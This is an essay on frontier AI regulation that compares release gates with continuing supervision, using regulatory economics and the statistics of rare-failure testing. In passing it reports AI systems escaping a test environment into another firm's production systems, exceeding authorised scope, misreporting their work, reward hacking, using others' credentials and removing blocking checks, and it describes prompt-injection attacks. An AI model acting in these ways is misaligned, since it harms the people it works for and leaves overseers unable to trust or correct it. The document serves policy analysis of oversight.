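# Can ongoing supervision address irreversible catastrophic harms from AI?

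## What a release gate is and what continuing supervision is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies build them, and some governments have begun to regulate them. One difficulty for regulators is that some of the harms people fear from these models would be irreversible. A group that has learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen keeps that knowledge after the company closes its account, and a company that has released a model for download cannot recall the copies.

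Some people conclude from this that a public authority must be able to refuse a release. Others reply that a single review just before launch is badly timed, because a model can do damage earlier, inside the company that built it, and can become more dangerous afterwards. An incident in July 2026 gives this reply some support. Models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count the case as evidence that outsiders who test a model only through an external interface, shortly before release, learn little about risks that depend on how the developer runs it in-house.

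Whether ongoing supervision can replace the power to refuse a model's release depends on what each involves and on what the developer still controls at each stage of the model's life.

### One model, from training to release

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. During training, the developer has the only copy and decides what data to use, when to stop, and whether to return to an earlier saved version (a checkpoint). Theft can end this exclusive control, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that it can happen before release.

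Internal use is a developer's use of AI models in its own research, testing and operations, such as writing code, running experiments, and helping to train, evaluate or monitor other models. It often overlaps with training. The developer still has the only copy of the model and can switch it off. But the model acts on live systems, with whatever permissions staff have given it, and may do so for months before anyone outside knows it exists. It is also hard to say when internal use begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a model that gradually passes from experiment to something the company relies on, with "no single triggering moment" for a legal duty.

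A developer may first offer a model to a few chosen testers or customers. Under this limited access, they send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can end the arrangement with any of them. Hosted access extends this to the public, who use the model through a website or an API (a channel by which other companies' software sends requests to it). Because the weights stay on its servers, the developer can run safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Safeguards are meant to limit uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that a model gives, compared with the tools they already have. If safeguards fail, the developer can turn to withdrawal, which ends all access. Withdrawal does nothing about answers that users have already received, so how much harm it can prevent depends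 largely on the detection delay, the time between a harmful act and its discovery by someone able to respond.

A hosted model can also gain abilities after release. Anderljung and colleagues describe how people have drawn new abilities out of models by telling them to reason step by step, connecting them to a search engine or a calculator, and training them further on specialist data. A review before release doesn't cover what customers later build on the model.

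Published weights, also called open weights, are model weights that anyone may download. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as an important public good because it lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study large models and hold their developers to account. They ask for more restraint only at the frontier. But a developer loses control of a model once its weights are published. It cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can train away the refusals and run the model on a private machine without filters.

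Some models are never released. A developer might keep a model in-house, use it to produce intellectual property, and sell that instead of the model. A rule that applies only at release would not cover such a model.

### The release gate

A release gate is a review that a model must pass before release. It requires evidence, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and an account of the safeguards, and a reviewer with enough expertise to judge that evidence and the power to refuse release. In most proposals, the reviewer is a public authority. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted deployment to none at all, and expect that release with added safeguards will often be the right one.

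In AI policy the idea goes back to the licensing proposals of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described two ways to enforce safety standards. A supervisory authority could penalise developers after they broke the rules, or the law could require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must properly test a medicine before selling it. The paper cited a Senate hearing in May 2023, a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported pre-approval of certain AI systems, and a call for a licensing regime by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND.

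They wrote that licensing suits only the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger. Theirs is the best-known early case for a release gate, but they also raised the main objection to relying on one. They doubted that a licence to deploy would be enough by itself, because models can be stolen before release and companies use models they haven't released, and they suggested adding a licence to develop.

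Several existing arrangements resemble a release gate but lack the power to refuse a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and kept testing it after release. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijacking technique into an attack that worked about half the time. This was good testing, and OpenAI presents it as a way to fix problems faster. But a developer that agrees to tests voluntarily may still launch its product regardless of what the testers find.

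California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closer to a release gate in timing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that both require a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. A gate would also require the developer to obtain consent.

### Continuing supervision

Continuing supervision is oversight of a developer throughout training, internal use and release, by people who have access to inside information and can choose what to examine. The fullest account of it for AI is Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

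In practice, supervisors start by gathering information. They may read internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings, interview employees at all levels and ask for more data without opening a formal investigation. Discretionary authority lets them decide how to respond to what they learn, whether by offering informal advice, requiring a change of practice, delaying a product launch or escalating to formal enforcement. Wills thinks this combination suits a field in which regulators know less than the companies and cannot yet say which rules would be right.

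The model for continuing supervision comes from banking. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank supervisor who first asks questions, then issues warnings, then gives orders, and can ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise capital. In nuclear power, the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

For AI, Wills proposes that the legislature bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would report regularly, and supervisors would then make requests about anything that looked worrying. At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices between companies. If serious risks appeared, they could delay deployments, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke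 a licence. Because the duty falls on the company, supervisors could also monitor unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the general case for this design in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

Wills identifies several risks of giving supervisors discretion. They may make arbitrary decisions, defer too much to an industry that pays far better than government, or be overzealous and block useful products. Companies may be unsure how to comply, and the secrets supervisors hold may attract hackers. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the risks of discretion, and where supervision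 could in fact achieve it. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

A periodic audit is narrower than continuing supervision. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the statute. The auditor checks a set list of requirements at a scheduled time, and systems that change from week to week go unexamined between audits. A developer's own monitoring can be constant and very detailed, and supervisors would rely on it, but the people who run it answer to a company that wants to release its models.

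Embedded assessment is the easiest of these to mistake for supervision. Outsiders carry out the evaluation, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. Under the options they describe, a serious finding could lead to no formal action, or be referred to a senior employee, a board or a government body. In every version, the assessors hand the finding to someone else, who may or may not have the power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They want supervisors to have independent funding and the authority to halt a defined list of actions.

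OpenAI's programme of November 2026 shows that outside assessors can have extensive access without authority, and that their access can also be limited. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors receive checkpoints, source code and training data as needed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms, which provide for six people over four months and two public reports. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

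Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds in the same article that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even if OpenAI accepted all these criticisms, assessors would gain access but still could not halt a training run.

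### When someone looks, and whether they can say no

The arrangements differ in when someone examines the system, either once before release or continuously, and, separately, in whether that person can say no.

| | Can report, cannot refuse | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks once, before release** | Voluntary testing, such as CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent | Release gate, such as the deployment licence in Anderljung and colleagues |
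| **Looks throughout training, internal use and release** | Embedded assessment, in the continuous form that Charnock and colleagues recommend | Continuing supervision with power to intervene, as Wills proposes and bank supervisors practise |

Much of the disagreement about irreversible harm comes from confusing when a review happens with whether anyone has the power to refuse. Someone can consistently object that a launch review looks at the wrong moment and still insist that somebody must be able to refuse. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction about human oversight of AI systems, which they also call supervision. They argue that oversight can detect a failure, but that any oversight meant to prevent one "ultimately requires control".

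The power to refuse can also apply before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a scheme in which companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval before starting one, as they would for a rocket launch.

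The table leaves out what happens when the official does nothing. At a gate, a developer whose application sits unread cannot release. Under supervision as Wills describes it, the company can usually carry on until a supervisor notices something and steps in. A legislature can change that default by adding approval points to continuing supervision, which are chosen steps that the developer may not take until the supervisor agrees. American meat inspection works similarly, since no plant may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

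## What makes a harm irreversible, and why that changes the decision

The power to refuse a release matters most when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Such cases are usually called "irreversible", a word that covers four different problems, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Some acts, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone. Publication does no damage by itself, and a developer who publishes a small model that is no more useful to a criminal than a search engine has harmed nobody. But permanence makes a misjudgement more serious, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if it later turns out to be dangerous.

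Some harms, such as death, cannot be repaired, and they can follow from a decision that officials are able to reverse. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and in Ethiopia, and the US government then grounded the type. The grounding could only keep other passengers off the aircraft. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) cites aircraft as an industry that relies more on the threat of lawsuits than on strict approval before launch, but a court can award the families of the dead only money.

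Much damage is partly reparable. A company that loses its files in a cyberattack may restore them from backups, but it cannot take back data the attackers copied. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a similar example. If people clear an old forest and let trees grow back, the new forest may look much like the old one, but its ecology will differ. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and how much they could undo it if they tried.

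Knowledge is also hard to remove once someone has it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) builds this into a mathematical model of research, on the ground that "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." Similarly, if a hosted chatbot gives a user a working method for making a pathogen, the user still has the method after the developer withdraws the model. Nobody has died at that point, and the user needs materials, equipment and time, so the police or a suspicious supplier could still intervene if somebody has noticed.

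Finally, people may lose the ability to correct a system. This could happen if an AI agent copies its own weights to a server outside its developer's control, or if a developer hands so much of its monitoring to a model that staff can no longer tell whether the monitoring works. Even if no harm has occurred yet, an error that engineers could have fixed in a morning now stays unfixed, as does every later one. Merger control has a milder version of this problem. The European Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, partly because it thought that integrating the two systems would be technically difficult. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, note that Facebook later integrated them anyway, which made a break-up more expensive.

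So a reversible release can cause an irreversible harm. In the pathogen case, the developer fully withdrew the release, which stopped anyone else from getting the method, but the first person still had it. An irreversible release can also cause a reversible harm, as when spammers use a published model, which nobody can recall, to flood a forum with junk that the moderators clear up in an afternoon. Knowing that a developer can withdraw a model is therefore little help in judging the harm unless one also knows what users could do with it before the withdrawal.

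### What it is worth to wait

The economic theory of irreversible decisions goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work that Claude Henry published the same year.

The OECD chapter explains the idea with a forest that an official can either clear for farmland or leave standing. The income from farming is predictable, but the forest may or may not contain valuable genetic material. In the chapter's numbers, waiting and then clearing the forest is worth 140, while waiting and then keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. An official who waits can use that information to choose, but one who has already cleared the forest cannot. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares clearing now with preserving forever, so it leaves out the option of deciding later.

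The chapter calls the missing amount quasi-option value. It is the expected value of waiting, minus the expected value of whichever permanent choice is better today:

QOV = E(wait) − max[E(act now), E(never act)]

Delay brings this gain only if the act is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and waiting will reduce the uncertainty. According to the chapter, there is no gain if nobody can learn anything in the meantime. The argument holds even for someone who cares only about average results.

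Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 300 if it is still deployed in period two. At the end of period one, everybody learns whether the model is dangerous, even if the developer has not released it.

If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now brings 10 in period one. In period two it has a 90 per cent chance of bringing another 10. Otherwise the developer withdraws it and gets nothing. The expected total is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Waiting gives up the first 10, so it is worth 9. Early release is better here because the developer learns the bad news in time to withdraw the model.

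If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can act on the news. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −10. Waiting is still worth 9, and never releasing is worth 0, so the quasi-option value is 9.

With those numbers, publication looks bad even without considering the option to wait. That option matters more when the danger is less likely. With a 5 per cent chance of danger, publishing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so an official who compared only "publish" with "never publish" would allow it, yet waiting is worth 9.5. For any probability between about 3.4 and 6.7 per cent, publishing at once is better than never publishing but worse than waiting. Below that range, the benefits lost through delay exceed the value of the information.

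In the earlier example of a model that the developer can withdraw, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model does some harm *h* before anyone withdraws it, releasing now is worth 19 − 0.1*h*, and waiting is better once *h* exceeds 100. As in the pathogen case, a gate may still be the better policy when the developer has full control of access, if enough harm can happen in period one.

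The OECD chapter also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on these calculations. It describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, where accounting for quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The chapter adds that there is little other evidence on whether this holds generally. In the AI example too, changing the assumed loss from 300 to 30 would alter the decision far more than any adjustment for the value of waiting.

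### What is lost by waiting

Delay can also cause permanent losses. People have argued for postponing cuts in greenhouse gases because climate science is advancing quickly and money spent on cuts can't be recovered. But the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of that warming is irreversible. The OECD chapter concludes that a proper analysis has to include both the unrecoverable spending and the damage that accumulates during the delay.

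The equivalent worry in AI is that a model held back for a year might have sped up the search for a drug, and that some patients will die before the delayed drug arrives. This objection is fair, and the example above accounts for it by treating the 10 that the public forgoes in period one as permanently lost. Even so, if the developer cannot withdraw the model and the chance of danger is 10 per cent, immediate release beats waiting only if the benefit in period one is more than 29, about three times the benefit in period two. Someone who opposes delay on these grounds has to argue that the early benefits are that large, that the danger is smaller or less likely than supposed, or that the review will produce no new information.

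That last argument is often the strongest. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* holds that delay can be better than action only if it leads to a better-informed decision or if the action will become more beneficial. It also warns that waiting sometimes means permanently losing the chance to act. A regulator that delays a model's release for six months, then decides on the evidence it had on the first day, loses six months of the model's benefits.

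### When only release reveals the danger

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that information arrives over time, whatever the decision-maker does. This is often doubtful for AI models, because people may not learn what a large number of users can do with a model until those users have it.

In the example, suppose that only release reveals the danger and that nobody can withdraw the model. The regulator then learns nothing by waiting until period two. Releasing late is worth 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −20, releasing now is worth −10, and never releasing is worth 0, so the regulator should refuse permanently. Waiting has no value of its own, and a gate that only postpones the release lowers the value from −10 to −20.

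Real gates use tests, which give the regulator some knowledge of which models are dangerous, but not perfect knowledge. Suppose that the tests catch a share *d* of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. The regulator waits a period, runs the tests and lets through whatever passes. The expected value of this policy is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × (10 − 300), which is 9 − 29(1 − *d*). On these numbers, it is better than refusing every model only if the tests catch more than about 69 per cent of the dangerous ones.

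Ottaviani and Wickelgren study activities whose value can be learned only by letting them go ahead. Their main example is a merger, and they suggest that the analysis also fits new drugs, genetically modified crops and oil drilling in sensitive places. A firm proposes an activity whose value to society, θ, may be positive or negative. If the regulator blocks it at the outset, nobody ever learns θ. If the regulator allows it, everyone learns the exact value of θ after one period, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo the activity at a cost *k*. The activity is worth θ in period one and *n*θ in period two, where *n* reflects how long its later effects last.

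Once θ is known, the regulator reverses the activity only if the future loss is larger than the cost of undoing it, which means that θ is below −*k*/*n*. The expected value of allowing the activity is therefore:

W = E[θ] + *n* · P(θ ≥ −*k*/*n*) · E[θ | θ ≥ −*k*/*n*] − *k* · P(θ < −*k*/*n*)

The terms are the average result in period one, the later value in the cases the regulator lets stand, and the cost of reversing the rest. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that if firms will go ahead once they have permission, the regulator should block an activity at the outset only when its expected value is negative and *k*, the cost of reversal, is above some threshold. Below the threshold, the regulator should allow even an activity that is expected to do more harm than good, because it can keep the activity if it turns out well and stop it if it turns out badly. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold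 because, when the regulator can cut off bad results, a wider spread of possible results mostly adds good ones.

The same rule applies in the AI example. Suppose a dangerous model does harm *h* before it is withdrawn, and withdrawing it costs a further *k*, say because hospitals and software companies have come to depend on it. Releasing now is worth 19 − 0.1(*h* + *k*), so a pound of harm before the withdrawal counts as much as a pound of disruption caused by it. If waiting would reveal the danger, waiting is better once *h* + *k* exceeds 100. If only release would reveal it, the alternative is never to release, which is better once *h* + *k* exceeds 190, so a regulator who can learn only by releasing should tolerate more combined harm and disruption.

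Nobody can undo the publication of model weights. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, once the cost of reversal, *k*, is so high that the regulator would never order one, the option to reverse has no value, and allowing the activity is worth (1 + *n*)E[θ], its expected value over both periods. Their rule is lenient towards a merger that a regulator can easily unwind, but for an act that nobody can undo, it depends only on expected value, and greater uncertainty no longer strengthens the case for allowing the act.

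Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a middle course, in which a regulator approves an activity with conditions and revises them as it learns. For an AI model, the condition might be a trial with a tenth of the users, on the developer's own servers. If the trial reveals the danger as reliably as a full release would, it brings a benefit of 1 in period one and causes a tenth of the harm, and the whole plan is worth 10 − 0.01*h*. When the danger can be discovered only through release, the trial is better than both full release and refusal for any *h* between 100 and 1,000.

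"As reliably" is doubtful because a trial with selected business customers may include nobody who wants to make a weapon. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that approving with conditions becomes much like blocking if the conditions greatly reduce what the regulator can learn.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren argue that the prospect of reversal also changes how firms behave. Some firms will not start an activity that would be good for society, because they expect to bear the cost of undoing it. The regulator may then do better to promise not to review the activity again, provided that it is beneficial on average. Other firms behave better to avoid a reversal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages partly to win goodwill with policymakers.

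For AI, the most important response is that a firm can deliberately make its activity harder to undo. If the regulator decides after the fact and cannot commit in advance, the firm picks a higher *k* than is good for society. A regulator that could commit to reversing any activity with an inflated *k* would remove this incentive. But the commitment works only if reversal is still possible. Publishing a model's weights raises *k* so high that no one can reverse the release, so the regulator has to make the threat before publication.

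### Approving before and withdrawing after

Most regulators can require tests before a product launches and order its withdrawal later, and courts can make the firm pay for damage. Henry and colleagues ask how to combine these tools. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Evidence comes from paid tests before launch and from use of the product afterward, perhaps at a different speed. The evidence is noisy in both phases, so confidence that the product is good rises and falls with each new result. Withdrawal costs nothing and ends both the benefits and the losses.

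A regulator with full control would set three levels of confidence in a product: a low one at which to abandon it during testing, a high one at which to launch it, and one in between at which to withdraw it after launch. A product therefore needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay on it. Testing before launch is worth paying for, even though evidence after launch is free, because a bad product does harm while people are learning that it is bad.

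Firms have different interests. In the model a firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. The right mixture of tools depends on how much of the benefit of a good product goes to the public rather than the firm:

- If the firm captures all of the benefit, it is enough to make it pay in full for any damage.
- If the public gets a moderate share, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and use some liability to discourage firms from testing products that aren't worth the expense.
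- If the public gets a large share, the regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient than the ideal, because the firm pays for the tests and strict standards would put it off.

A supporter of light regulation could cite the last result, since the public benefits of AI may be large. Henry and colleagues add that leniency is less necessary if the regulator can subsidise research. More importantly, the result applies to products that cause harm gradually. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice might be one such product, because complaints accumulate, doctors notice, and the developer corrects or withdraws the model before most of the harm occurs.

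An appendix to the paper replaces the gradual evidence with a single event. If the product is bad, a disaster of size *D* will happen at some random moment. Until then, each day without a disaster makes everyone more confident that the product is safe, so nobody has a reason to withdraw it. The regulator withdraws the product only after the disaster, when the damage is done. The strictness of the withdrawal standard therefore makes no difference, and the regulator can rely only on approval beforehand and liability afterwards. Henry and colleagues still find that approval should be more lenient than the ideal when the public benefits are large, but that ideal now accounts for *D* on the assumption that withdrawal can't prevent the disaster. Liability is a poor substitute for prevention where the company could never afford the damages.

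Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a related conclusion about the quiet period before a disaster, using a model in which knowledge is permanent. Their developer learns privately about a technology's dangers and, at any given level of confidence, wants to take the research further than the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They find that the rule with the best guaranteed result is a fixed fee, no further tax on research, and a hard limit on how far the research may go.

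Before the limit, the developer can respond to what it discovers, including by stopping early, but at the limit it must stop, however confident it has become. Without a hard limit, the outcome for the regulator can be arbitrarily bad, because after several uneventful months the developer may be just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would have stopped.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't recommend holding technology back forever, which they call a different kind of tragedy. A regulator that is also learning should adjust the limit as its confidence changes. Their rule is more like a series of limits on how far a developer may go than a single decision on launch day.

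### Which assumptions fail for AI

These economic models fit some AI systems better than others. A hosted AI model whose faults show up gradually is close to the main case in Henry and colleagues, where the economics favours releasing fairly early and being truly willing to withdraw. A hosted model that could help someone make a weapon is closer to the case in their appendix. Published weights match the extreme case in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, where reversal is impossible. Several of the economic models' assumptions fail for all three kinds of AI system.

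One assumption in Henry and colleagues' model is that test results are public, so the regulator sees the evidence. They defend this by pointing out that drug companies have to disclose their trials, but an AI developer knows a good deal about its systems that no outsider does. Giving supervisors access to internal documents, as Wills proposes, would bring the real situation closer to the assumption, so the fact that it doesn't currently hold counts in favour of continuing supervision.

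Another assumption is that bad news arrives promptly. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, everyone learns the truth after one period. But a person who has obtained a recipe for a pathogen has every reason to hide it, so the developer may find out only when people fall ill. A long detection delay has the same effect as a large *h*, because withdrawal is still possible but comes too late to matter much.

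The models also assume that a product doesn't change after launch. In Henry and colleagues, it is good or bad from the start, and people gradually discover which. But customers add tools to an AI model and train it further, so a year of safe use is weaker evidence about the next year than it would be for a drug.

The calculations above also assume that a product can do no harm before launch, so that waiting only means losing some benefit. But the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, and a thief can steal weights that a regulator has barred from release. Waiting is therefore worth less than 9, by an amount that depends on how the developer runs the model in the meantime. A release gate cannot reduce that amount. The calculations also assume that the decision-maker controls whether the technology gets out at all. If a rival in another country publishes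 a comparable model during the wait, most of the danger arrives anyway and the delay achieves much less.

The hardest assumption to replace is that someone can put numbers on the probability and size of the loss. A 10 per cent chance and a loss of 300 were convenient choices, and no one has measured the real figures for a future model. The OECD chapter says that the scale, probability and timing of climate catastrophes may all be unknown, but argues that waiting can still help by revealing something about the probabilities. That is some comfort if people would survive the disaster and learn from it. If the disaster ended the ability to correct mistakes, there would be no second period, and a regulator would have to decide without ever having seen an example.

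## The argument for a release gate, premise by premise

Waiting is worth something only if it leads to a better decision, and a release gate gives a named reviewer the job of making that decision. The argument for giving a public authority this power has five premises:

1. Some frontier model could enable a catastrophe.
2. Release is the step after which nobody can undo it.
3. A review before release can find the danger.
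4. The reviewer would then refuse.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

Most of the dispute is about whether a review can find the danger, but each of the other premises also has weak points.

### Some model could enable a catastrophe

OpenAI's own classification supports this premise. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with that ability might attack many hospitals or electricity suppliers at once.

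An objector can accept this and still say nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule, and that anyone imagining the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it. In the cyber case, the same ability helps software companies find and fix their own flaws.

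Specialists also disagree about what a given model can do. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress when it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside tester, found both gains and losses, and two leading experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats.

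These disagreements weaken any claim about a particular model, but they do little to weaken the premise, which is only that some model could enable a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell also describe the opposite mistake of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. The premise therefore justifies examining each new frontier model, but not presuming that any particular one is dangerous.

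### Release is the step that nobody can undo

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it, but cannot undo the harm that users have already done with it.

The objection is that the danger may exist before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another use. A model that fails its review stays on the developer's servers, where thieves may copy it and staff may keep using it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* makes a similar point and recommends that governments decide which systems are too risky before anyone builds them.

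A supporter of the gate can concede this, since a rule about release needn't deal with every danger. Even a model that one company holds carelessly is available to far fewer people than one anybody can use.

It is also hard to say when a hosted model is released. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to a limited set of organisations at first and promised it to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI's *path to astra* had already explained that only a group of testers would initially get access for advanced cybersecurity work. On 29 September OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A regulator could reasonably treat any of these steps as the release. When a model's weights are published, the release is clearly the upload.

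### A review can find the danger

The best evidence for this premise is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it described its work to users.

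GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than its predecessor at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", in which an AI stops before finishing the job. But the model sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools unsafely. A company that judged its models only by how much work they finished would probably have released it. OpenAI's testers found the fault before any customer had the model.

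Outside testers can also measure differences between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, measured how often models engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reviewer could use these figures to decide which developers to question first.

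Both examples concern common faults. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news story did not identify. OpenAI often writes such evaluations after seeing a particular kind of failure, so its testers know what to look for. A fault must also happen fairly often to visibly lower the score. A fault that leads to a catastrophe might be much rarer, the model might hide it, or it might appear only after somebody connects the model to a new tool.

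### Failures too rare for a test

Suppose that a model fails dangerously with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails about 3 times in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure. Testers who see 10,000 clean trials can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate means about 3,000 failures a day.

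The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. A test with *n* clean trials can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. To get the possible number of failures down to one a day at 10 million uses a day, testers would need about 30 million clean trials. Real tests are less informative than this formula implies, because trials are rarely independent. Ten thousand variations on fifty scenarios reveal much less than ten thousand unrelated situations. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

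One reply is that most uses of a chatbot could never go catastrophically wrong. If the worry is deliberate misuse, only requests from people who want to do serious harm count. If one use in 100,000 is such a request, 10 million uses a day include 100 of them. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, about one would succeed each month.

Testers can also look for failures on purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor" agents that change a task after each response to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An hour of such testing may reveal more than thousands of ordinary trials.

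But attackers search too, and they keep trying until something works. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, the share of these attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with Astra. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through at the old rate, and about 330 at the new one. This is a large improvement, but software can make 330 attempts quickly. The developer of a hosted model might notice the attempts and close the account, but if the weights are published, attackers can run the model themselves with nobody monitoring them.

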